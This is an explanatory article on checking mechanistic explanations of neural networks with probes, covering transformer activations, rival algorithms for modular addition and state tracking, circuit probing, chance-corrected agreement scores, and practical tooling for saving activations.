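# Using probes to check mechanistic explanations of neural networks

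## Mechanistic explanations, activations and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, using numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect all of these numbers and still not know how it arrives at its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain this. A mechanistic explanation describes which quantities a network computes, where and in what order it computes them, and how they produce the output. An explanation can fit everything the network does and still be wrong about how the network does it, so researchers need ways to check it. One of the easiest is to train a probe, a small classifier or regressor, to see whether it can recover a given quantity from the numbers the network computes internally.

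### Inside a transformer

Most current interpretability work studies transformers, the architecture behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers). It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, keeping one vector at each token position.

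Each layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between positions: for each position it computes a weight for every position up to that one, and adds together transformed copies of the vectors there in proportion to the weights. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Both blocks add their output to the vector and leave the rest of it standing. With h for the vectors that enter a layer, and leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the layer computes

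h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ enters the next layer. This running vector is the residual stream. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, show by unrolling the two equations, the residual stream at any layer equals the original embedding plus the sum of everything that the blocks have written up to that point. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the prediction for the next token. The whole run from tokens to logits is a forward pass.

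An activation is the vector of numbers that part of the network produces for a given input, at one layer and, in a language model, at one token position. For a text of 100 tokens, a model with 12 layers and a residual stream 768 numbers wide yields 1,200 residual-stream activations of 768 entries each, not counting the blocks' separate outputs. Each block only adds to the residual stream, so a quantity that one layer writes can persist through many later layers. Finding it at a given layer therefore does not show that the layer computed it.

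### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Addition on a clock face is the standard small example. Ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock, or 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and found two different methods that the networks used.

Both algorithms start by placing every number on a circle, so that the number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a fixed angle per step (30° on an ordinary clock). In the Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, the network then adds the angles for the two inputs, a and b, by multiplying coordinates according to the identity cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v. It gives each candidate answer c the logit cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

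The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of doing this multiplication. On a 12-hour dial, 10 and 3 sit at 300° and 90°, and their midpoint lies on a line through the centre at 15°. The midpoint of every other pair that sums to 1 on the dial, such as 12 and 1 or 11 and 2, lies on the same line, so the line identifies the answer. The method works poorly for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. This weakness appears in the logits as an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks to zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle.

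"The network adds modulo 59" correctly describes the behaviour of both kinds of network, but it doesn't specify which of the two methods a network uses. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a starker example. A program could correctly predict every next board position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, without containing anything that deserves to be called a model of the game. If a lookup table and a method that computes the answer give the same outputs on every input tested, those outputs can't show which one a program uses. The difference matters on other inputs, where the table has no entry but the method may still work.

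Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn this contrast into a definition. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it yields the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the model's own activations at that layer, over some stated distribution of inputs. They count an explanation as mechanistic when it meets four conditions:

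- it concerns the network itself, and not the software around it such as a prompting scheme or a search tool;
- its parts are things really present in the network, as opposed to convenient fictions;
- it gives a continuous causal chain from input to output, without unexplained gaps;
- evidence could show it to be false.

Barez and colleagues define "mechanistic" more by method. They call an analysis mechanistic if it examines the model's internals and supports causal claims through interventions, which means changing activations during a run and observing the output. Under either definition, a correlation between an activation and some property of the input is not a mechanistic explanation.

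It is harder to say in how much detail an explanation must match a network, as modular addition shows. *The Clock and the Pizza* treats its two algorithms as qualitatively different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that both kinds of network carry out one abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, despite their low-level differences. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) offers a related hypothesis that the networks compute the same geometric map, from a pair of positions on two circles to one position on a third, but break it into different intermediate steps. All three views allow for different intermediate quantities, which a probe can look for. But an explanation that specifies only "an approximate Chinese remainder theorem" predicts less about particular activations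 than one that names the midpoint of two points on a circle, so it gives a probe less to test.

### The origin of the probe

The word comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They took image classifiers, froze them, and at each layer trained a separate linear classifier to predict the image's class from that layer's activation h:

probe(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

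Here W is a learned matrix, b is a learned vector, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. Training a probe changes only the probe's own parameters, because no training signal flows back into the network. In ResNet-50, an image network, the probes' error on validation images fell almost continuously, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last.

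Others had the same idea at about the same time. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to work of 2015 and 2016 that predicted grammatical properties from word vectors and from the hidden states of translation systems. He writes the method in a general form that covers all of these: a model f maps an input x to an output, f_l(x) is the activation at layer l, and the probe is a second function g from f_l(x) to a property z. In the notation of a single activation,

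ẑ = g(h)

where ẑ is the probe's prediction. The property need not be the model's own answer. Alain and Bengio described a probe as a way of asking whether there is any information about some factor, left as a blank to fill in, at a given part of the model. To check a mechanistic explanation, a researcher fills the blank with an intermediate variable, a quantity that the model computes along the way if the explanation is right.

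### Present, decodable, used

"Information about z" can mean at least three things, and a toy network with two input bits, a and b, shows how they differ. Let the variable of interest be d, which equals 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match.

Suppose the activation at the first layer is the pair (a, b). Then d is present in the activation, because a and b determine its value, but no linear probe can read it. A linear probe on two numbers draws one straight line across a square whose corners are the four possible inputs, and no line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). The best line gets three of the four corners right.

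Now suppose an MLP block adds a third number, ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), which equals d for all four inputs. The activation at the second layer is (a, b, d). At this layer d is linearly decodable, because a linear probe can recover it perfectly by putting all its weight on the third entry.

Whether the network uses d depends on the output layer. If that layer gives the third entry a nonzero weight, changing the entry changes the output. If it instead copies a and gives the third entry a weight of zero, changing the entry has no effect. The probe scores 100% in both cases because it takes only the activations as input.

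Presence is the weakest of these claims. Alain and Bengio started from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, which implies that a signal cannot gain information about the input as it passes from layer to layer. They compared a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump holds at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture would let a person recognise the lion in time to react. *Before the Choice* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. In a deterministic model the complete input constrains every later activation, so the interesting question is how the model organises information it already had. A researcher who showed only that some function, however complicated, recovers z from the activations would have learned mostly about the data. For this reason Li and colleagues restrict the probe in advance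 to a class of simple functions, usually linear ones, and also require that no function from the same class can recover the variable directly from the input.

A probe tests the middle claim directly. If a linear probe predicts z on held-out examples, z is linearly decodable from that activation on similar data. But a network can make a variable easier to decode without any training. When Alain and Bengio probed a digit classifier whose weights were still random, the first layers' features alone cut the probe's test error from 8% to 2%.

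Real networks, like the toy, don't always use the information a probe can decode. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as its tokens, to count between one and ten black shapes. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count from a patch that held a shape with more than 90% accuracy. Yet when they overwrote such a patch's activation with one from an image with a different count, the model's answer did not change. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but the same kind of swap changed the answer from one to two or back. One small model and 20 pairs of images are thin support for any general rule about layers, but they are enough to show that neither decodability nor use guarantees the other.

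*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case in a language model. On trials where the model had chosen the wrong answer from about 50 candidates, a linear probe on the final layer's residual stream, one step before the output, still picked out the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate of chance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a model's activations into many separate features and ranks them twice, once by their weight in a probe for truthful versus deceptive answers and once by their effect on the model's own choice of "true" or "false". Many features with a large weight in the probe seemed to have little effect on the model's choice, though a smaller group influenced both.

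Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction. Harding proposed in 2023 that an activation represents a property only if it carries information about the property and the system uses that information for its task. A third criterion, that the activation must also be able to misrepresent the property, is disputed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt it, while *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success at a particular task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version of the information criterion requires enough information to train a successful probe, which conflates the presence of information with its decodability. It is better to keep the two separate when checking an explanation, because whether the explanation is correct often depends on the form in which a layer holds a variable.

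### Agreement

An explanation that specifies intermediate variables assigns each of them a value for every input. A probe trained on some of the inputs predicts a variable's value on the rest. Agreement is how often the probe's prediction matches the explanation's value on those held-out inputs, compared with a stated baseline such as always guessing the most common value.

A probe test can count against an explanation, because the explanation can fail it. Suppose someone explains the toy network by saying that d is available in linear form at the first layer. The best linear probe there is right on only three inputs out of four, so the explanation is wrong about where d is linearly available, even if it is right about the output. In a large network, a low score is harder to interpret, since it may also come from too few training examples or from a variable that the model holds in some non-linear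 form. Barez and colleagues therefore list "not encoded" among the conclusions that researchers should not draw from low probe accuracy. A low score is still evidence against the more specific claim that a simple readout of the variable exists at that layer and position, and this evidence gets stronger as other reasons for the low score are ruled out.

High agreement supports an explanation's claims about what information is available at which points in the network. Barez and colleagues would go no further than that. They regard probing as most productive for generating hypotheses, and they consider it a mistake to use probe results to support causal hypotheses. That seems right for the causal links in an explanation, which need to be tested with interventions. But a mechanistic explanation also makes claims about where information is represented and in what form, and if those are false,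 the causal account built on them is false too.

A high score supports an explanation more strongly if rival explanations predict a low one. A probe for the sum a + b near the output should do well on both a Clock network and a Pizza network, since both produce the right answer, so it cannot favour either explanation. Even a wrong explanation can seem to score well until it is compared with a better one. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the embeddings of their Pizza network and compared its logits with the two formulas, the Clock formula accounted for about 75% of the variance and the Pizza formula for over 99%.

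## Turning an explanation into predictions a probe can test

A probe can test an explanation such as "the model finds the quotient first and then takes the remainder" only after someone specifies what the quotient is for a given input, which activation should hold it, and what a model that worked differently would hold instead. Specifying these before training the probe gives a label for each variable and input, and a list of activations to probe.

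### Writing the explanation as a program

The easiest way to get the labels is to write the explanation as a short program and record every intermediate value as it runs. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, did this for small transformers that they trained to extract digits. Each prompt gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from zero at the right. The model must output that digit of N written in base B, which is

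⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod means taking the remainder. As a program, the formula has four steps. For N = 255 and B = 16 it produces these values:

| D | B^D | N / B^D | Rounded down | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 255 | 255 | 15 |
| 1 | 16 | 15.94 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.996 | 0 | 0 |

The rounded quotient and the answer differ only in the first row. They are equal whenever the requested position is at or beyond the leading digit, so on those prompts a probe that reads the answer would seem to read the quotient. Researchers can avoid this aliasing by including many prompts on which the two values differ.

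The architecture determines part of where in the network each value can appear, which the formula doesn't specify. The prompts list N, then B, then D, and attention gives each position access only to itself and earlier positions. So nothing at the digits of N can depend on B or D, and the quotient could first appear at the position of D. If a probe at the digits of N seemed to predict the quotient better than N alone allows, that would point to a mistake in the data. The program also sets a rough order across layers, with B^D appearing no later than the quotient and the answer appearing last.

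The probe results matched this order. Darade and Thorat scored the probes by R², the share of a number's variance that a regression accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. At the position of D, the probe for B^D reached 1.00 at layer 0, and the probes for the rounded and unrounded quotient both peaked at 0.96 at layer 2. The probe for the answer peaked at 0.94, at an output position in the last layer. A linear regression on N, B and D themselves reached only 0.25 for B^D, 0.50 for the quotient and 0.33 for the answer.

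The explanation still failed a causal test. Darade and Thorat replaced what the output positions read from the position of D with what they would have read in a second prompt. When the second prompt differed only in D, the model gave the second prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. When it differed only in N or only in B, the model's answer never changed. If the output positions had been reading a quotient from there, changing N or B should have changed the answer too. The model may still do something like the formula's arithmetic at the output positions, whose computation Darade and Thorat did not analyze. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in the language model OLMo-2-1B, where probes for the variables of a candidate algorithm had a high R² but the matching intervention failed.

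### Finding where rival explanations differ

The digit formula had no explicit alternative that predicted different probe scores. To find different predictions, a researcher writes out at least two programs for the same behaviour and looks for a variable, layer or input on which they differ.

Researchers can build networks for which the correct explanation is known by using very small programs. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, and Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It compiles two programs for the rule "the previous token is a and the current token is b". The programs give the same output at all 98 positions in the 30 possible binary strings of one to four tokens, so only their intermediate steps can tell them apart.

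The paper then removes from the residual stream a pair of directions that the compiler had used, and tests which candidate pairs can reproduce the effect on the logits. The correct pair left practically no error, and every wrong pair with a name in the program left a relative error of at least 0.67. But the best of 500 random pairs left an error between 0.009 and 0.058, which is uncomfortably close to the correct pair's result. When the fit could also mix the two directions freely, the test stopped distinguishing between candidate pairs in three of four cases. Probes carry the same risk, because a readout with more freedom can fit more rival explanations.

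In a network that training produced, nobody has the answer key, but each rival still implies a pattern of probe scores. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, worked these patterns out for language models that track a set of objects through a series of rearrangements. After each rearrangement the model must give the current order, or state. They considered four algorithms:

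- a sequential algorithm applies one rearrangement per layer, from left to right;
- a parallel algorithm finds every state within a fixed number of layers;
- an associative algorithm combines neighbouring rearrangements, so that the stretch it has covered doubles with each layer;
- a parity-associative algorithm first finds each state's parity (whether an odd or even number of swaps produces it) within a fixed number of layers, and works out the rest by doubling.

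For a series of T rearrangements, a linear probe at layer l should then find the following:

| Algorithm | Share of states readable | Same, for T = 16 and l = 3 | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | l/T | 19% | rises in step with the states, or stays flat |
| Parallel | all, from a fixed layer on | depends on that layer | all, from a fixed layer on |
| Associative | 2^l/T | 50% | rises in step with the states, or stays flat |
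| Parity-associative | 2^l/T | 50% | all, from a fixed layer on |

All four algorithms give the right answer if the network has enough layers, so a probe near the output can't tell them apart, just as it can't separate Clock from Pizza. The growth in the readable share separates the sequential algorithm from the associative one, and the parity probe separates the two that work by doubling. The parity column must allow for a flat line because a model can represent a state without making its parity linearly decodable. Li, Guo and Andreas found that models across a range of sizes and architectures learned one of the two doubling algorithms, and found no evidence for the other two. Besides probes, they used interventions, attention patterns and the models' errors.

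It is worth predicting which variables should be absent, and where, because an explanation that lists only what should be present would also fit a model that holds every variable everywhere. For example, if a model processes rearrangements sequentially, a probe at layer 3 should not be able to read the state after ten of them.

The choice of inputs affects whether a probe can distinguish two explanations. If they assign the same value on 95% of the examples, a probe that perfectly follows one agrees with the other 95% of the time. Only the remaining 5% can distinguish them, so a researcher can collect more such inputs or score them separately. The way an explanation encodes its variables also matters. In a network trained on the board game Othello, for example, linear probes recovered the board state much better when researchers labelled each piece as belonging to the player to move or to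 the opponent than when they labelled it black or white.

### Two ways to compute a² − b²

In *Uncovering Causal Variables in Transformers Using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to compute a² − b² modulo 113 and tested two rival explanations of how it does so. The model could add a² and −b², or it could multiply a + b by a − b, since a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b). With a = 10 and b = 3, the first method adds 100 and 104 (which is −9 modulo 113) to get 204, or 91 modulo 113. The second multiplies 13 by 7 and also gets 91.

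The network took three tokens as input (a, b and a final marker) and produced its answer at the marker. It was trained on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. If the first explanation is right, a probe at the marker should be able to read a² and −b² but not a + b or a − b. The second explanation predicts the reverse.

Lepori and colleagues used a linear probe, a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer of 256 units, and a method of their own called circuit probing. Circuit probing searches for a subset of a block's neurons whose outputs are similar for inputs that share a value of the variable and dissimilar for inputs that don't. A simple classifier, which sees one example output for each value, then has to label new inputs by finding the nearest example. For comparison they ran an intervention called boundless distributed alignment search. It learns which part of the activation acts as the variable,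 swaps in that part from another input, and counts how often the model's answer changes as the explanation predicts. At the attention block the results were:

| Method | a² | −b² | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nonlinear probe | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Circuit probing | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Alignment search (successful swaps) | 98% | 99% | 1% | 1% |

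At the MLP block, the alignment search succeeded only 2% of the time for every variable, which suggests that the attention block does the squaring.

The linear probe's row is weaker evidence than it seems. There are only 113 possible values of a, and the network represents each token by a vector of 128 numbers. If these 113 vectors are linearly independent, a linear probe can assign any label to each of them, so it could read a² at the marker even if attention had only copied a there. It could not read a + b this way, because a + b depends on both inputs. A network that copied a and b to the marker and then computed (a + b)(a − b) in its MLP block could produce much the same row.

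Lepori and colleagues confirmed this worry in a further experiment, where they trained a network on a² + b modulo 113, a task that doesn't require b². Linear and nonlinear probes still read b² with 100% accuracy, while circuit probing scored 54.9%. Chance for circuit probing is effectively 50% on squares, because two numbers share each nonzero square (2² and 111² are both 4 modulo 113). A circuit that only passes on which number it received will match the stored example for one of the two and miss the other. The 99% in the first experiment is well above chance, so the circuit must have mapped both numbers to nearly the same output. Together with the successful swaps, this is good evidence for a² − b².

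The near-zero scores for a + b are also easy to misread, because the activation at the marker did contain some information about a + b that the probes failed to extract. An activation that reveals a² and −b² determines a and b up to their signs, which leaves at most four possible values for a + b. The best possible decoder would therefore be right about a quarter of the time, but the nonlinear probe was right only 1% of the time.

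Other causal tests gave more mixed results. Removing the circuit for a² cut the model's test accuracy from 100% to 0.8%, and removing the one for −b² cut it to 0.9%. But each of these circuits contained about 53% of the parameters, and removing that many could break a block whatever the circuit computed. For a + b and a − b, the search returned an empty circuit, so there was nothing to remove.

Lepori and colleagues also tried counterfactual embeddings, a method that edits an activation until the probe's output changes to a different value and then runs the rest of the model on it. The edits always changed the linear probes' outputs, but the model produced the matching new answer in at most 1% of cases. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the edits exploited quirks of the probe and damaged the activation for the model, which seems right given the successful swaps. Without the swaps, the result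 would suggest that the model doesn't use a² at all. In a last test, which needed no access to the activations, they trained the network further, and it learned to compute a² faster than a new network did but a + b more slowly.

### A variable the task does not need

In their multitask experiment, Lepori and colleagues directly tested a prediction that a variable would be absent. They trained a one-layer transformer on two tasks, with a token at the start of each input to show which task applied. Task 1 depends on a mod 29 and b mod 31 and ignores a third number, c. Task 2 depends on a mod 29 and c mod 23 and ignores b.

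All three kinds of probe read the needed variables with high accuracy at the final token. Only the nonlinear probe also read the variable that the current task doesn't use. A plausible reason is that attention let through some trace of the unused number in a form that a linear probe couldn't use, and the nonlinear probe had enough capacity to learn which remainder went with which trace. Control tasks measure this capacity by giving a probe arbitrary labels to memorise.

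The alignment search supported the linear probe's account for the variables it could test. Swaps at the attention block succeeded 93% of the time for both Task 1 variables, and 93% and 94% of the time for the Task 2 variables, compared with 3% or 4% at the MLP block. The search could not test the ignored variable, c, because no causal account of Task 1 includes it, so none predicts the effect of swapping it.

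Lepori and colleagues then compared two ways of removing a variable. One was to delete the circuit that circuit probing had found. The other was amnesic probing, which erases from the activation everything a linear probe could use to read the variable. The figures are the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Variable removed | Circuit deleted: Task 1 | Circuit deleted: Task 2 | Erased: Task 1 | Erased: Task 2 |
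|---|---|---|---|---|
| a mod 29, found on Task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| b mod 31, needed by Task 1 only | 3.2% | 28.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| a mod 29, found on Task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| c mod 23, needed by Task 2 only | 48% | 4.8% | 3.7% | 4.5% |

If the network computes the shared variable once and uses it for both tasks, removing it should ruin both, while removing a variable that only one task needs should mainly harm that task. Deleting the circuits partly confirmed these predictions, but the task that should have been spared still dropped to 28.1% or 48%. The separation also depended on which weights were deleted. The circuits for b and c overlapped almost completely in one of the attention block's two weight matrices, so Lepori and colleagues deleted them only in the other. Amnesic probing ruined both tasks every time, so it couldn't distinguish the variables.

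Counterfactual embeddings did no better. Editing the ignored variable should not have changed the answer, but it cut accuracy to 1.8% on Task 1 and 2.3% on Task 2, about as low as editing a needed variable did. An intervention that breaks the model whichever variable it edits can't distinguish rival explanations, and neither can a probe that decodes every variable.

### Comparing a block's input with its output

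An explanation usually claims that a particular block computes a variable. The residual stream may have carried the variable there from an earlier layer, so the obvious check is to train the same kind of probe on the block's input. Alain and Bengio did this in their digit classifier, with probes before and after every convolution, activation function and pooling step. Before they trained the classifier, probe error fell most across the first ReLU, which has no weights to train.

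If a linear probe can read a variable from both the block's input and output, the block may have just passed it through. If the probe succeeds only on the output, the block probably computed the variable or turned it into a linear form. If the probe succeeds only on the input, the block has added something that hides or cancels the variable.

In a transformer, it also helps to probe the block's output before it is added to the residual stream, so that information already in the stream isn't attributed to the block. *Conditional probing* (2021) makes this comparison more carefully by measuring how much a representation adds to a baseline. If the baseline is the block's input, a researcher trains one probe on the input alone and another on the input and output together. If the second probe does no better, the block has added nothing that this kind of probe can use.

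"Added" has to mean "made usable", because the data-processing inequality rules out a gain in information. The proof for a single block is short. Let z be the variable, h everything that enters the block, and u what comes out. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and the chain rule splits the information that h and u jointly hold about z in two ways:

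I(z; h) + I(z; u | h) = I(z; u) + I(z; h | u)

In a deterministic block h fixes u, so u adds nothing once h is known, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative. It follows that

I(z; u) ≤ I(z; h)

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) applies the same argument layer by layer to show that a deterministic model can't gain information about which features belong to which object.

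Unlike ordinary mutual information, probe accuracy can increase through computation. In the toy network with two input bits, the MLP block raises the best linear probe's accuracy on d from 75% to 100%, although the pair (a, b) already determined d. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a kind of information that depends on what the observer can compute, and which can also increase through computation. Comparing linear probes before and after a block measures a change in this kind of information.

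The inequality applies to the block's complete input, which for attention means the vectors at every position it can read, so the vector at a single position can still gain information. In the a² − b² network, the marker's vector is the same for every pair before the attention block, so it holds no information about a². Afterwards it can hold all of that information, which comes from the position of a and amounts to about 5.8 bits when every value of a is equally likely. An MLP block works on one position at a time, so the vector there is its complete input, and a rise in probe accuracy across the block can only come from a change in the form of information already in that vector. When accuracy rises across an attention block, a researcher has to probe the earlier positions too, to learn whether the block computed the variable or copied it from another position.

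The conclusion also depends on the kind of probe. In GPT-2 Small, Lepori and colleagues looked for the circuit that determines whether a verb should be singular or plural. Deleting circuits did the most damage in layer 6's attention block, and circuit probing scored higher on the MLP blocks after that layer. They suggest the information needed to decode the subject's number is present at the final position after layer 6 but not before. But their linear probes could decode the number from early layers and stayed at ceiling accuracy through the rest of the network. The circuit-probing scores may show a change in how the later blocks can use the number, but they don't show that it first arrives at layer 6.

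### Scoring agreement

With zᵢ for the explanation's value on held-out input i, and ẑᵢ for the probe's prediction, agreement over n inputs is

A = (number of inputs with ẑᵢ = zᵢ) / n

A useful baseline for this figure is how often the two would match by luck. Suppose the explanation assigns value k to a share pₖ of the inputs and the probe predicts k for a share qₖ. If the predictions had nothing to do with the labels beyond these shares, the expected agreement would be the sum of the products, Aₑ = Σ pₖqₖ. The chance-corrected score, known as Cohen's kappa, is

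κ = (A − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of luck, and it is negative for anything worse.

If a variable has two values, a probe might agree with the explanation on 90% of inputs. When the explanation's labels and the probe's predictions are both split evenly, the agreement expected by chance is Aₑ = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and Cohen's κ = (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.80. When both are split 85 to 15, Aₑ = 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and κ = (0.9 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. In the second case, a probe that always predicted the more common value would reach 85% agreement with a κ of zero.

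The correction is small when a variable has many values. Chance agreement is 0.9% for a + b modulo 113, where each value is equally common, and 1.8% for a², because most squares come from two numbers. Corrections this small make no difference to a gap between 100% and 0%. The correction matters a good deal for yes-or-no variables with a rare "yes", which are common in explanations of language models.

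Kappa corrects only for how often each value occurs. A probe can still have a κ close to 1 if it uses some other property of the input or does the computation itself. Kappa also counts every miss equally, which suits categories but not quantities such as N / B^D, where a prediction of 15.9 for a true value of 15.94 is nearly right. R² is better for such quantities. Both measures equal one minus the probe's error divided by the error of a baseline, which is a guesser with the same mix of predictions for κ and the mean for R².

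## Recording inputs, activations and outputs in files

To compute any of these scores, a researcher needs the model's activations and the values the explanation assigns. Running a large model takes much longer than training a linear probe, so researchers usually run the model once, save what they need, and train every probe from the saved files. These files, together called an activation dump, hold the run's inputs, activations and outputs, joined by example and token position.

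"Input" and "output" can refer to the whole model or to a single block. The model's input is the prompt, and its output is the response or the logits used to generate it. A block's input is the tensor (an array of numbers) that enters it, and its output is the tensor that leaves it. A dump often needs both the tensors, to compare a block's input with its output, and the prompts and responses, to check whether the model did the task correctly.

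### Copying a tensor while the model runs

The first step is to load a fixed version of the model. A model's name on a hosting site can point to different weights or a different tokenizer after an update, so the loading code should give the exact revision. The next step is to attach hooks. A hook is a function that the software calls each time a chosen module of the network, such as an attention block, finishes running. PyTorch, the library behind most of these tools, passes the hook the module's input and output. In outline:

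```
model = load(name, revision)
model.eval()                      # turns off random training steps

def copy_output(module, inputs, output):
    saved["layer 16"] = output.detach().cpu()

hook = model.layers[15].register_forward_hook(copy_output)
for batch in prompts:
    logits = model(batch.token_ids)
    write(batch.example_ids, batch.token_ids, saved, logits)
hook.remove()
```

This hook copies a tensor to ordinary memory and returns nothing, so it does not change what the model computes. *The Hook System*, from the interpretability library TransformerLens, explains that when a hook returns a tensor, that tensor replaces the original activation and the rest of the model runs on it. Interventions use this mechanism, but it also means that an editing hook left over from an earlier experiment will corrupt every later dump. TransformerLens automatically removes hooks that belong to a single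 run, but not hooks that someone adds by hand. Comparing the logits on a few prompts with those of a freshly loaded model will expose a leftover hook.

Module names determine which tensor a hook copies. *Extract activations for interpretability*, the Kempner Institute's guide to its KempnerForge software, uses a typical scheme in which `layers.0.attention` is the attention block's output before it joins the residual stream, and `layers.0` is the residual stream after the whole layer. The guide recommends starting with at most three to five layers, spread over the early, middle and late parts of the network. That suits exploration, but to test an explanation that names particular layers, researchers should record those layers and some where the explanation predicts that the variable is absent.

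Some quantities never pass through a hook, such as the attention weights in fast attention routines, which compute and use the weights in one fused operation without storing them as a tensor. DMI's *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison by the developers of a rival to vLLM's capture tool, notes that neither tool can record these weights unless the user changes the attention routine.

Hooks can also fail without raising an error. The KempnerForge store records nothing if a module returns an unusual data type, and each new run overwrites the previous capture. The nnsight library lets users write code as if they already had the model's internal values. In version 0.8.4, a GPT-2 block returns a plain tensor, but attention modules return a tuple whose first item is the tensor. Code that takes the first item of both will get only the first prompt of the batch from the block. If it then selects the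 last token, it will get the last entry of every token's vector instead. Checking every saved tensor's shape against the expected number of prompts, tokens and vector entries catches these mistakes.

### The contents of a record

Here is an invented record for a language model answering a digit question like those in Darade and Thorat's experiment. Position D is 0, so the rounded quotient differs from the answer.

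| Field | Example value |
|---|---|
| Example ID | 000417 |
| Group ID | N255-B16, shared by all prompts with this number and base |
| Prompt | "What is digit 0 of 255 in base 16, counting from the right?" |
| Prompt template | full text of the template, or a hash of it |
| Token IDs | 41 integers |
| Labels | B^D = 1, quotient = 255, answer = 15 |
| Model revision | commit hash of the weights and tokenizer |
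| Layer | 16th of 32 |
| Hook point | output of the whole layer, before any normalisation |
| Position | 40 (counting from 0), the last prompt token |
| Activation | row 2,936 of a tensor file: 4,096 numbers |
| Logits | the 50 highest at position 40, with their token IDs |
| Response | "F" |

The group ID lets a researcher keep related prompts on the same side of the train-test split. The token IDs matter more than the prompt's text because they record what the model received.

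It is convenient to keep the small fields in a table and the activations in separate tensor files. *HuggingFace Activation Datasets* describes this layout for lmprobe, a library for training probes on language models. A Parquet file (a table stored column by column) holds the prompts, labels and other metadata, and safetensors files hold the tensors. The safetensors format stores named arrays and cannot run code when a file is opened. KempnerForge writes one file in `.npz`, NumPy's format for a set of named arrays, with one array per module.

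Extraction software often saves much less than a full record. vLLM is a system for running language models quickly on many requests, and its *Hidden State Extraction* documents a feature that writes one safetensors file per request. Each file holds only two tensors, the token IDs and the activations, and the activations have the shape tokens × layers × vector entries. Neither tensor gives the label, the template, the model revision or the layers the user chose. Someone who extracts layers 3, 18, 33 and 36 has to record separately that the second position on the layer axis holds layer 18. A vLLM script for launching extraction therefore includes an instruction for users who choose layer IDs to pass the same ones to the training script.

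To join labels to activations, the researcher looks up each row's example ID:

```
labels = {r.example_id: r.quotient for r in label_table}
X, y, groups = [], [], []
for r in index:                       # one entry per saved vector
    if r.layer == 16 and r.position == r.last_prompt_position:
        X.append(activations[r.tensor_row])
        y.append(labels[r.example_id])    # stops if the ID is missing
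        groups.append(r.group_id)
```

The order of the two tables doesn't affect this code. For labels that vary within a prompt, the key has to be the pair of example ID and position. Labeling words also requires choosing which token gets the label when a word splits into several. In a model that processes tokens from left to right, the last token of the word is usually the best choice, because it is the first position where the whole word is available.

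### How much space the files need

A model with a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, run on 10,000 prompts of 200 tokens each and saved at 2 bytes per number, needs

10,000 × 200 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 16.4 GB

for one layer, and about 524 GB for 32 layers. Saving one vector per prompt reduces this to 82 MB per layer, or 2.6 GB for all 32.

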